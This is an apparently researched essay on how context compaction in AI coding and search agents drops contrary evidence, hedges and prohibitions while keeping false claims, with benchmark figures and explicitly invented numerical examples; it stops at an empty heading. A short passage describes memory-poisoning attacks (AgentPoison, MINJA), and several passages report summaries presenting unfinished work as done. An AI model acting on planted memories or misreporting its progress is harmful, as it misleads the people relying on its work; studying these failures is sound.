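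A summary entry can have a source and still be false, because the source may be wrong. In one CompAct-Bench search for an unnamed critic, Qwen 3.7 Plus wrote in its summary that the critic's name had seven letters. The claim came from spam pages in the search results, so checking whether it had a source would not have exposed the problem.

Jev also labeled many supported entries as unsupported. In the 300-entry sample, it recognized only 64.2% of the entries that the annotators considered supported, so Min and Chen describe their unsupported shares as upper bounds. Their published percentages imply that the annotators found no support for only 53 of 298 entries, or about 18%, while Jev would have marked about 45% of the sample as unsupported. The sample contained equal numbers of decisions and TODOs, so this comparison does not give a precise correction for the full set, but it suggests that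 the 67.7% figure for TODOs is considerably too high.

The same arithmetic makes the failure tracing harder to interpret. About 19 of the 24 incorrect entries in the sample had support, compared with 4 of the 29 entries that the failing actions carried out. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of support, since the tracing counted only environment outputs and the sample also counted the previous summary. Repeated failures on similar tasks may explain some of the rest. Either way, lack of support is a poor guide to whether an entry is false, even though many of the harmful entries in this study lacked it.

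### False additions compared with omissions

In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined coding and web-search agents running on two fairly small models. Roughly 90% of the compaction failures came from the compressor leaving something out. The rest involved invented or altered information, sometimes combined with an omission.

The exceptions could still be serious. In one coding task, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. After it finished the first file, the summary changed the task to "Remove the function from everywhere". The agent did so, and the tests failed. In a search task, the agent had identified an 18-inch-tall performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary named Jeffrey Hudson instead. Hudson was a real 17th-century courtier famous for his small size, so the compressor may have taken the name from its training data, as Gemini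 apparently did with TEA.

CompAct-Bench shows a similar imbalance. Across all its summaries, the compressors omitted 25.3% of the items needed to continue and distorted 5.6%. Min and Chen probably found more harmful additions partly because OpenClaw requires a list of pending work and a slightly altered instruction can easily make an AppWorld task fail. A search agent depends more on facts it found earlier, so omissions are likely to hurt it more.

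The two categories also overlap. In Tamba's case, the values from A1 and A2 may have been correct, and "completed" became misleading because the summary didn't mention that the script had terminated. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether this is a false claim or an omission.

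## Why the summary keeps the claim and drops the evidence against it

Compressors omit things far more often than they distort them. In Tamba's case, the summary kept the two results but omitted the exit code. If omission affected claims and evidence equally, a false claim would often disappear along with the observations against it. Five causes could make the loss one-sided, though some have better support than others.

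| Possible cause | Support |
|---|---|
| A claim is shorter than the evidence against it | Measured for compression in general, argued for this effect |
| Prompts ask for goals and next steps more than for doubts | Measured for the prompts, argued for their effect |
| The evidence consists of many small failures | Conjectured, with one related measurement |
| Hedges and sources look like detail | Measured in science summaries and, less directly, in agents |
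| The compressor shares the false belief | Conjectured |

### A claim takes up less room

In the TypeError job, "Fixed the TypeError in main.py" is five words long, while the test output that refutes it might run to a hundred lines. A compressor can copy the sentence without making the summary much longer, but it has to shorten the output or drop it.

In one CompAct-Bench task, the agent had to name a yacht that a spotted shag, a New Zealand seabird, attacked in February 2014. The history covered only seven rounds, and about 94% of its 35,800 characters were raw search results. Spam pages kept naming a yacht called Peregrine, and the agent noted that they seemed to echo its own query. The correct name, Seeker 1, appeared twice among the same results. Each of the twelve compressors had room for only about 3,600 characters. All of them kept Peregrine as an unverified name, while nine dropped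 Seeker 1 and the other three mentioned it only as part of the spam.

All twelve continuations used up their three remaining actions without searching for Seeker 1, but the agent with the full history never searched for that name either. It guessed that a birding magazine had carried the story and found the yacht there, so the missing name may have been less crucial than Chen and colleagues suggest. None of the continuations submitted Peregrine, and the warning that it was unverified probably helped.

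A tight length limit explains why the raw output disappears, but not why the compressor leaves out even a brief statement of the evidence. "Tests still fail" is shorter than the claim it refutes. Across the benchmark, the length of the history also had almost no correlation with success after compaction.

### Prompts ask for plans

Most of the prompts that Min and Chen surveyed ask for decisions or next steps, with good reason. *You don't need long context* (2026) compared ways of compacting software-engineering sessions. The compacted versions that best preserved accuracy contained a nearly word-for-word copy of the task, a record of the agent's current work and intentions, and anything else directly relevant to later steps, such as a plan and the conditions for finishing. A failed attempt belongs on this list only if the compressor predicts that it will matter again.

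*Compaction Traps*, an essay on agent engineering, argues that summaries preserve goals well but lose "why-not records". In its example, a tool fails to write a file because of a permission error, and the agent switches to another approach. The summary mentions only that the agent has been writing output files, so the agent tries the same write again. The essay cites a benchmark in which agents with compacted context scored about 4 out of 10, against 6 for agents with full context. It attributes the gap to rereading files and repeating failed operations. This is weak support because the essay doesn't name the benchmark.

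*CompactionRL* (2026) trained a coding agent with compaction and compared the agent's summaries with those of an agent trained without compaction. It scored different kinds of content separately.

| What the summary should preserve | Trained without compaction | Trained with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirements and constraints | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Current state of the code and tests | 3.28 | 3.53 |
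| Key failures, diagnoses and rejected approaches | 3.38 | 3.48 |

Failures scored below requirements for both agents, and the gap was wider for the agent trained with compaction. But for the agent without that training, the current state scored even lower than failures. The differences are also small, so the table only modestly supports the idea that summaries neglect failures in particular.

In CompAct-Bench, by contrast, explicit rejections usually seem to survive summarization. A summary that dropped or reopened an explicitly settled question was involved in none of the runs that failed early and in only 3.6% of those that ran out of actions. Errors about progress, such as the status of finished work, were involved in 55.2% and 44.6%, respectively. But a failed command from which the agent never drew a conclusion wouldn't count as a settled question, and *Compaction Traps* is about that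 kind of record. Among the failed runs in CompAct-Bench, the agent also repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary lacked an important fact.

### Many small failures

Evidence against a claim often arrives in pieces. In the search for TEA, a compressor could reasonably have treated any one failed search as trivial. *KVMem* (2026), which describes how to run very long agent histories on a consumer graphics card, argues that in general a compressor has to choose what to keep before later questions arise, so it may drop unremarkable evidence that later turns out to be essential.

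In *Slipstream*, Chen and colleagues describe a search in which the agent had partly verified one candidate, Tom, and had not checked two others, Declan and Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification, and the agent never returned to Tom, who was the right answer. The omission probably looked harmless because nothing yet showed that Declan and Brian were wrong.

Tirmazi and colleagues made the closest related measurement. They put a set of 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service and told the service that later questions would only be about whether a given item was in the set. After compaction, the answers were close to random guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for testing set membership, made far fewer errors. A control experiment showed that the errors came from information lost in compaction.

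Whether an agent has already searched a house is the same kind of question. The result suggests that summaries are bad at preserving long lists of small facts, even when the compressor can identify which facts matter. But a real agent has far fewer than 15,000 failed attempts to remember, and a summary may well preserve a list of twenty.

A compressor can also correctly summarize many small failures as evidence against a claim. In the CompAct-Bench task about the journalist Dana G. Smith, DeepSeek V4 Pro condensed some thirty rounds of failed checks to "no evidence found so far; possibly she never won one". This may have been easy because the agent had been asking whether Smith won the award, so every failed check bore on that question. If an agent instead takes its claim for granted and looks only for the next place to search, the context contains no such question to connect the failed checks.

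### Lost hedges and broader claims

Better measurements exist for ordinary summaries than for agent histories. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether a summary made a conclusion broader in any of three ways:

- It dropped a limit on who or what the result covered.
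- It changed the past tense, which describes one sample, to the present tense.
- It turned a finding into a recommendation.

For instance, according to one abstract, specific doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary, the drug became "an effective and safe treatment option". The change would be similar if an agent's summary turned "the tests passed before the last edit" into "the tests pass".

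If models widened and narrowed claims equally often, summarizing would add noise but would not systematically strengthen what the agent already believed. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 80 had only restricted conclusions and 20 had a broad one. With a plain request for a summary, the newer models changed them as follows:

| Model | Restricted conclusions made broad | Broad conclusions made restricted |
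|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

The first three models clearly tended toward broader claims, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened and narrowed conclusions about equally often. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the originals, although the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to significant.

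The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in specialists' summaries of the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the plain request, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved with that instruction. Lowering the temperature to zero, which makes a model's output less random, cut the odds by 76%.

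The study measures the scope of claims more than the loss of hedges. Words such as "suggests" and "may" often survived in summaries that had become too broad. The study also used old models, and nobody in it had to continue a task from a summary. CompAct-Bench reports the closest equivalent for agents: in about half of the failed runs, a summary presented an open question as settled.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may be responsible, because the people who rate answers may prefer confident ones. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites two studies that fit this explanation. In one, models tended to be helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty. In the other, their stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Both studies concern the models' own answers, so they make it plausible, but don't show, that the same tendency affects a compressor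 reporting what an agent believed.

Sources may disappear for a similar reason. In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) argue that an agent's history has a clear causal structure, in which a tool call produces an output, the output informs a decision, and the decision leads to an action. They argue that a prose summary turns this structure into a story and erases the links the agent would need to revisit its reasoning. They propose an alternative to summaries but don't measure how often this loss happens.

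Some safeguards may be lost because the agent never wrote them down. The last step of the Smith task was to find out which of three co-authors had presented at a 2010 conference. Most continuations settled on the first trio they found and named one of its members, even though some had noticed that only spam pages linked that person to the conference. The agent with the full history looked for independent confirmation and found an archived list of presenters. The list included the right answer, Nathan Hellyer, but nobody from the trio.

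Chen and colleagues conclude that the summaries left out a rule about testing an answer before submitting it. That is hard to prove, because the history contained no such rule. But the history did include thirty rounds of checking one award, which may have served as an example of caution, and the summaries kept only the result of those checks.

### When the compressor shares the belief

A compressor that treats it as true that the guard wants TEA may interpret a failed search as a sign that TEA is elsewhere. It would then keep the goal and drop the failure without detecting a conflict. This is a conjecture, but models do show a general bias toward interpreting evidence to fit an earlier claim.

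*DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new information undermines it, and found statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. The bias nearly disappeared on one type of reasoning when Qwen3-32B used extended thinking, so a compressor that reasons before it writes might do better. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies the bias at an earlier stage, when a model chooses which evidence to look for. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier findings that models often hold on to knowledge from training when text in their context contradicts it, which would be the relevant problem for TEA.

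None of these works tests context compaction. A direct test would have a model summarize the same history twice, once with a false belief planted in its instructions, and count how many observations contradicting that belief remained in each summary.

The existing cases suggest that a compressor can adopt a belief by reading about it. In the school task, all twelve compressors adopted the agent's gold-rush guess, although they came from several companies. But a compressor reading the transcript fresh can also notice what the agent missed. In the CompAct-Bench search for an unnamed critic, the agent tried about fifty names in 145 rounds. It never followed up on an obituary of the critic, the novelist Chinua Achebe, which had appeared in round 3, or on the article it needed, which had appeared in round 22. GPT-5.6 Sol connected the two in its summary and marked the answer as unconfirmed, and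 the agent then confirmed it in three actions. The other eleven compressors missed the connection.

### Lost evidence stays lost unless the agent looks again

Nothing computed from a summary alone can recover information that the summary dropped. This follows from the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Let X be a fact about the past, such as whether a test failed, H the full history, M the summary, and Y anything that a later step works out from M alone. Then:

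```
I(X; Y) <= I(X; M) <= I(X; H)
```

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Each stage can preserve or lose information about X, but it cannot add any. So a stronger model, a longer chain of reasoning or a second reading of the summary won't recover the test result.

*KVMem* illustrates this with two different histories that produce the same summary. Suppose the tests passed after the patch in one history and failed in the other, but both summaries contain only "Fixed the TypeError in main.py". The next model call receives the same text either way, with nothing to show whether the tests passed. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that summarizing is equivalent to a known problem in which one party sends a single message of limited length and another must answer questions using only that message.

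The inequality sets a limit but doesn't explain what the compressor drops, since it would hold equally well for a summary that kept every failure and lost every claim. The agent may also spot an error when the summary contains hints of it, such as a caveat or a contradiction between two entries.

The important exception is that the agent can observe the environment again. If it reruns the tests, it gets new information that never passed through the summary. What the model learned in training can also help, because it doesn't depend on the summary either.

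What an agent can recover by inspecting its environment depends on what the environment stores. Chen and colleagues tested coding agents that had neither the history nor a summary. Three quarters of the way through the tasks, these agents solved 71.9% of them when they could work from the partly edited code, but only 15.6% when they had to start from the original code. Agents given a summary as well as the edited code solved 86.1%. Edited code shows what the agent changed, but Chen and colleagues note that it doesn't directly show which alternatives the agent rejected. So the environment often preserves successful steps better than failed ones, which puts evidence against a claim at a further disadvantage.

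### An invented example with numbers

Even an agent that keeps seeing new evidence can stay wrong if each summary resets its confidence. This example and all its numbers are invented.

An agent starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favor of a claim, which is a probability of 75%. It then tries things that would probably work if the claim were true, and they fail. Each failure is independent of the others and multiplies the odds by 0.8. With the full history, ten failures give:

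```
3 x 0.8^10 = 0.32,   probability = 0.32 / 1.32 = 24%
```

Suppose the harness compacts after every five failures. By the first compaction, the odds have fallen to 0.98 to 1, or roughly even. But the summary includes the claim without qualification and omits the failures, so the next reader starts at 9 to 1. Five more failures lower the odds to 2.95 to 1, or 75%, and the next summary resets them to 9 to 1.

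The table adds a middle case, in which the summary drops the failures but keeps the original 3-to-1 estimate. Each figure is the probability just before the next compaction.

| Failures so far | Full history | Failures dropped, 3-to-1 estimate kept | Failures dropped, claim stated flatly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 24% | 50% | 75% |
| 15 | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| 20 | 3% | 50% | 75% |

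After ten failures, dropping the evidence accounts for the difference between 24% and 50%, and dropping the hedge accounts for the rest. An agent that starts at odds of 9 to 1 needs ten failures in a single window for its confidence to fall below 50%. If every window contains nine or fewer, its confidence never falls that low, even after a thousand failures in total.

A summary as short as "about even odds after five failures" would have prevented this. The next window would have started where the last one ended, and the agent would have reached 24% after ten failures, just as with the full history.

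In practice, an agent's failures are often related. Two searches of the same building, for example, are not fully independent tests. Related failures would lower confidence more slowly, even with the full history. A language model also doesn't calculate odds this way, and it may not treat a flat statement as 90% certain.

### Agents with their full history also cling to errors

The agent might have kept its false claim even without compaction. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave search agents a wrong hypothesis and compared them with agents that received none. In one comparison, both agents opened documents containing the counter-evidence but still gave different answers. The paper also suggests that working on a wrong approach can keep an agent pursuing it, and not only because the context is longer.

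CompAct-Bench supports this alternative too. In 45.9% of the failed runs where the label applied, the agent acted on an unresolved hypothesis as if it were established. It did so only 5.2 points more often when the summary had presented an open question as settled. If bad summaries were the main source of the agent's overconfidence, the difference would probably be bigger, although figures from failed runs alone can understate an effect.

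Compaction sometimes helps an agent drop a wrong idea, as it apparently did with Smith. In the search for the critic, the agent with the full history needed 49 more actions to finish, while successful runs that continued from the summaries took a median of 14.

CompAct-Bench shows that losing or misreporting evidence can make an agent fail when it would otherwise have recovered from its error. It cannot show what share of all persistent errors began that way, or how often agents with their full history never recover. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without compaction, which removed any task where it usually kept an error until the end.

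To tell the two explanations apart, developers have to put the evidence back. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a case in which the compacted history drops an observation about a wrapper, which is code that surrounds other code, and the agent recommends removing the wrapper. A reviewer blames the missing observation. To check this, the developers would run the same task repeatedly in pairs, once with the observation in the summary and once without it. If the agent keeps the wrapper only when the summary includes the observation, the reviewer was right. If it recommends removal either way, a better summary would not have helped.

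## What happens when summaries are summarized again

Losing the evidence once is enough to leave an agent with a false claim, but a long run goes through compaction many times. Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate". Tirmazi and colleagues analyze only a single compaction, which they regard as the most favorable case because each later compaction starts from the output of an earlier one. They leave repeated compaction as an open problem.

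Repeated rewriting can cause forgetting, where a true entry disappears, or distortion, where an entry stays but its meaning changes. It can also cause entrenchment, where a false entry stays and becomes harder to remove as the run continues. An error becomes accepted fact through entrenchment, but most experiments on repeated rewriting measure forgetting or distortion.

### How one false entry becomes several

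In the TypeError job, the first summary contained the false line "Fixed the TypeError in main.py." This table continues the invented example through two more compactions.

| Boundary | What the agent did beforehand | Summary entries that depend on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patched main.py; the tests still failed | "Fixed the TypeError in main.py" |
| 2 | Met a similar error in a new feature, blamed the settings loader and rewrote part of it | The line above, plus "Remaining type errors come from the settings loader" and "Next, convert the loader's other values" |
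| 3 | Converted the values and explained why in a code comment | The lines above, plus "The loader must convert every value before main.py reads it" |

The agent cannot tell that the first line has no basis, so it looks for the cause elsewhere, and that search fills the new history. At the second boundary, the compressor receives a long stretch of work on the loader, which would make little sense if main.py were still broken. That work can look like confirmation that main.py is fixed, even though none of it tested the file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that "repetition can make an obsolete plan appear current".

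Min and Chen count the previous summary as a source, so an entry carried over from it counts as supported. This is partly why the unsupported share in their summaries fell from 29.2% at the first compaction boundary to 12.6% from the third onward.

After a few more compactions, the original error may be harder to find. A compressor could drop "Fixed the TypeError" as outdated and keep the rule about the loader. The summary would then contain no false statements about main.py, but it would still include instructions that only make sense if main.py works.

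Each window also gives the agent new chances to notice the mistake. The next failing test might well point back to main.py, and the loop continues only if the agent avoids such evidence or explains it away. When Min and Chen traced failures, they found agents acting on bad entries, but they didn't follow those entries through later summaries. The full loop is therefore plausible, but their data don't confirm it.

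### Correcting one copy leaves the others

Suppose the agent reopens main.py and fixes the bug. The next compressor then has a good reason to update the first entry. It has less reason to remove the rule about the loader, which doesn't mention the original bug, and it can't remove the code comment, because that is in a file rather than the summary. If the agent reads the comment a week later, it may add the rule to its summary again. In the Gemini runs, the goals, the summaries and the critic's advice could have restored a deleted claim in the same way.

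Some invented numbers show why this matters. If four entries depend on the error and a correction removes each with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, the chance of removing all four is:

```
0.8^4 = 0.41
```

At least one entry remains 59% of the time. That figure is probably too high for entries in the same summary, because a compressor that identified the mistake would tend to remove them together. OpenClaw's prompt also helps a little by instructing the compressor to prune "stale, duplicate, or superseded details" from the previous summary. But a conclusion drawn from a false claim isn't a duplicate of that claim, and nothing marks it as superseded.

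### Small differences in retention add up

A compressor needs only a slight preference for claims over qualifiers to separate them eventually. Suppose each rewrite keeps a claim 98% of the time and its qualifier, such as "tests not rerun yet", 80% of the time. These rates are invented. If they stay constant and the two losses are independent, the probabilities are:

| Rewrites | Claim survives | Qualifier survives | Claim survives without its qualifier |
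|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.66 |

The values in the last column start to fall after about eleven rewrites, because by then the qualifier is nearly always gone and the claim itself is slowly disappearing.

Ten rewrites is a realistic number for a coding agent. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran several frontier models in the open-source harness OpenCode. When they triggered compaction at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models compacted their context 15 to 28 times per run on average. In the Gemini Pokémon harness, which compressed old summaries again every 1,000 turns, ten rewrites would have taken about 10,000 turns.

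There is some evidence that real retention rates differ by at least this much. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 coding sessions between real users and Claude Code, using a language model to extract 269 user instructions. The next compaction summary omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what the agent should not do or touch. These prohibitions differ from qualifiers on claims, but both limit what the agent should do or believe rather than describe the work itself.

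The least realistic assumption is that the rates stay constant. An entry that has survived five rewrites is probably the kind that compressors tend to keep, so it should have a better than average chance of surviving the sixth.

### Most unsupported entries disappear at the next boundary

Min and Chen measured how long entries last in OpenClaw's summaries on AppWorld. They tracked decisions and TODOs, which they call reasoning entries, from the summary where each first appeared. The last column shows the values expected at a constant survival rate of 20.5%.

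| Summaries later | Unsupported entries still present | Supported entries still present | Unsupported, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 22.6% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 6.6% | 0.2% |

Every summary, first or later, nevertheless contained about four unsupported reasoning entries. Min and Chen conclude that the compressor writes most of them anew at each boundary. This counts against the simplest account of entrenchment, in which one false line passes unchanged from summary to summary for the rest of the run. Unsupported entries also don't seem more likely to survive than supported ones, which disappeared almost as fast at first and lasted somewhat longer after that.

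However, the table says less about how long false beliefs last than it might appear to:

- **Rewording counts as disappearance.** Min and Chen matched entries by their text, allowing only small differences in spelling or punctuation. If "Fixed the TypeError in main.py" becomes "The main.py type error is resolved", the old entry counts as gone and the new one as new. OpenClaw's prompt encourages such changes by asking the compressor to "re-distill" the previous summary.
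- **Many entries ought to disappear.** A TODO should vanish once the agent has done it.
- **The figures cover all runs.** Min and Chen included successful runs as well as failed ones, and their annotators judged most unsupported entries in a sample to be correct. They don't report how long the false ones lasted.
- **Some runs ended early.** Of the 243 runs that produced a first summary, only 152 produced a second. Min and Chen don't say how they counted entries that had no next summary to appear in. If they counted these as gone, the survival rate among entries that did face another rewrite would be closer to a third.

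Entries copied from an earlier summary should count as supported, so the four unsupported entries are, almost by definition, mostly new. A summary may also contain inherited entries that this count leaves out.

The later rows suggest that a minority of entries is much more persistent than the rest. At a constant survival rate, less than 1% of entries would remain after three summaries, but 5.3% did. Two groups of entries could produce roughly this pattern. If 30% had a 60% chance of surviving each rewrite and the rest had a 3.5% chance, the shares remaining after one, two, three and four summaries would be 20.5%, 10.9%, 6.5% and 3.9%. This is an inference from the published figures that Min and Chen do not make. The pattern could also arise if the later rows include only runs that lasted long enough to be summarized that many times, because entries may last longer in longer tasks anyway.

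The figures also don't show which entries persist. One guess is that statements about finished work last longer than plans because they are never crossed off. "Fixed the TypeError in main.py" would then be one of the entries that persist.

Part of the turnover is probably chance. Cim and colleagues had each of four models summarize the same history ten times, then scored how similar the summaries were in meaning, with 1 being identical. Average similarity was between 0.65 and 0.83 for histories of about 4,000 tokens, and between 0.47 and 0.62 for histories of about 96,000 tokens. An entry, whether true or false, can therefore drop out by chance even when it is as relevant as before.

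### Forgetting over many rewrites

Summaries that are rewritten many times lose important information. Salle and colleagues tested this on ProgramBench, where an agent has to recreate a program that it can run but whose source code it doesn't have. The task prompt sets three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. When OpenCode compacts the context, its summary replaces the whole history, including that prompt, so the rules remain only if the summary restates them.

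A language model checked each summary for the three rules. On average, 0.92 were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the summarizer was prompted to include constraints that should persist. Salle and colleagues explain that the losses accumulate because nothing restates a rule once a summary has lost it.

The averages combine three very different models. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. If the models with the worst summaries also compacted most often, they would produce more of the late summaries, and the average would rise even if no individual run got worse. Losses probably accumulate, but the increase may be slower than the curve suggests.

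*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of memory compression, includes a small experiment on facts instead of rules. A model read a long document chunk by chunk and periodically replaced its working memory with a summary. The document contained twelve facts, and the model recalled between 33% and 56% of them at the end, doing worst when compaction was most frequent. Recall stayed near 95% when the original chunks were kept and the relevant one was retrieved for each question. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is tiny by current standards, so the gap between the two methods is more informative than the exact percentages.

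Forgetting can also happen all at once. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a case they call "context collapse". An agent working through AppWorld tasks kept a growing document of useful strategies, and a model rewrote the whole document after each task. At step 60 the document contained 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without one.

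This is a single case, and the document held strategies for use across tasks, while a compaction summary records progress on one task. It still shows that assuming a constant retention rate can be badly wrong, because sixty rewrites preserved a great deal and the next one deleted nearly all of it. The collapse would also have deleted any false strategies in the document.

People were rewriting running summaries before coding agents existed. Salle and colleagues trace the practice to work on summarizing whole books, which Chang and colleagues studied in *BooookScore* (2024).

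### Distortion along a chain

Psychologists have long studied how stories change as people retell them, as in the game of telephone. Researchers now run the same experiment with language models. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) built chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous message and an instruction to share its important parts with the next AI agent.

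The starting text was an invented 195-word news article about a city renovating its libraries, with 26 marked pieces of information. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 remained, in a text of about 50 words. The chain had lost about two thirds of the information by step 20 and then changed little. The final messages were still about the library project, so a reader who had never seen the article might not suspect anything was missing.

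The city's name survived in every chain, and the budget figure was also among the most durable details. Half of the quotes, percentages, claims and hedges disappeared within one to three steps. These results only partly agree with *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), which argues that compression discards specific numbers and exceptions first and keeps general patterns. A number can apparently last if it is central to the story.

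Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that repeated transmission inflates certainty, because hedges disappear while the statements they modify often remain. However, the article contained only two hedges, and claims as a category disappeared just as fast. Their next study measured certainty directly. They wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and scored each from 0 (very tentative) to 10 (absolutely certain). The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and had converged on about 4.4 after 100 steps. Cautious texts did become more confident, but by less than the confident texts became more cautious.

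If summaries behaved the same way, "probably fixed" would drift toward "fixed", but "definitely fixed" might also lose its emphasis. After repeated rewriting, a guess and a well-tested result would sound equally reliable. That would still hurt an agent, because it could no longer tell which entries to check.

Another study in the same paper shows a change in meaning that a count of facts would miss. The source text described three perspectives on how organizations should handle personal data and attributed each to people who hold it. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 perspectives remained, and the text was more likely to present the topic as a framework, sometimes with numbered lists. A similar change in an agent's summary might turn "the reviewer thinks the loader is at fault" into the heading "Loader faults".

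Other chain experiments also show that small changes can accumulate, but the result depends heavily on the setup. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) repeatedly translated texts and found more distortion in longer chains, with the amount depending on the languages involved. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked properties such as positivity and difficulty, and found that texts drifted toward particular levels, depending on the starting text, the instructions, the model and its size. An agent's compressor has more detailed instructions than a model passing on a message, so it may preserve different things.

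These chains also have no contact with an environment. No new information enters after the first step, so a lost fact can't be rediscovered. When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to rewrite the final message for a human reader, the average number of surviving elements rose only from 8.7 to 8.8. Unlike a telephone chain, an agent can rerun a test, and it can also do new work based on an error, as in the table above.

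### Entrenchment is harder to measure

*What to Keep, What to Forget* predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of compactions, because a stored mistake influences what the agent retrieves, and the next summary builds on that. Its experiment measured forgetting by testing whether the model could still recall twelve true facts. The model took no actions that could have produced misleading new history, so the experiment did not test the predicted feedback.

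The survey also describes two attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA, in which an attacker plants a false record in an agent's long-term memory and the agent later retrieves it and acts on it. These attacks show that a false record can mislead an agent long after it was stored. Unlike accidental errors, however, these records are designed so that the agent will retrieve them.

Zhang and colleagues also cite research on automatically improving prompts, in which repeated revision kept producing nearly identical instructions for writing software tests. The revised prompts often inherited the faults of the original prompts. This is closer to entrenchment, since an error survived a process meant to improve the text. However, the text was a prompt, and no agent was gathering evidence about whether it was true.

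None of these experiments plants a false claim in an agent's summary and tracks its meaning across several boundaries. An experiment that did this could show some agents contrary evidence soon after the first boundary and show others the same evidence five boundaries later. If claims become entrenched, the second group should correct the error less often, or leave more of the conclusions drawn from it in place. It would have to match claims by meaning, because exact matching would miss a false belief that survives in different words.

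A rewrite that can lose the evidence can also lose the false claim, which makes the claim less likely to become entrenched. Min and Chen's figures suggest that most entries don't last long. A false claim that persists for days must therefore be among the minority that last, or something must keep reproducing it. The agent's own work can do that, as in the TypeError example, and so can the model's training, as may have happened with TEA.

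## How much compaction harms agents in controlled tests

Experiments give very different estimates of how much compaction harms agents. In CompAct-Bench, agents completed an average of 56.7% of tasks after one compaction, although they had solved each of those tasks in all three attempts without it. Salle and colleagues found no measurable loss for two frontier models, one of which compacted its context about fifteen times per run.

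Most of these experiments record only whether the agent completed its task. Their results combine every kind of harm, including forgetting, so they set an upper limit on the damage false claims could have done but don't measure that damage.

### Little loss at large context limits

Salle and colleagues varied how much context could build up in OpenCode before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. They used ProgramBench and two other benchmarks that give an agent hours of work. In PaperBench, the agent reproduces a machine-learning paper, and in PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model. They ran each task twice at each setting.

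Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both accept about a million tokens, each scored about the same on PaperBench and ProgramBench at every compaction threshold, although the number of compactions varied roughly sevenfold. Claude averaged 4.9 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and 0.7 at the highest, while GPT-5.4 averaged 15.1 and 2.0. The PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely compacted.

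GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did score lower on PaperBench when compaction began earlier. It scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. Its ProgramBench score stayed roughly flat. Newer models may write better summaries, or they may have had more training in continuing from one. In either case, compaction would probably matter less for today's strongest models, which are newer than all four in the study.

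Changing the compaction method didn't help. These are PaperBench scores at the 160,000-token threshold:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model summarizes its own history | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Same, but without the earlier reasoning | No clear change | 0.43 | No clear change |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, writes the summary | No clear change | 0.43 | 0.18 |
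| Same as baseline, plus the full history in a file | No clear change | No clear change | 0.24 |

The last row is surprising because the agent could have opened the file and recovered anything the summary had lost. It may have seen little reason to check the file because it trusted its summary.

The study could easily have missed a moderate loss. Its PaperBench results come from three papers, with six scored runs per setting, and its ProgramBench results come from two programs, with four scored runs per setting. The scores also leave out runs that produced no valid submission. Salle and colleagues report the rate of such runs for each method but not for each threshold, so any extra failures at low thresholds would not appear in the results.

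### Larger losses at small limits

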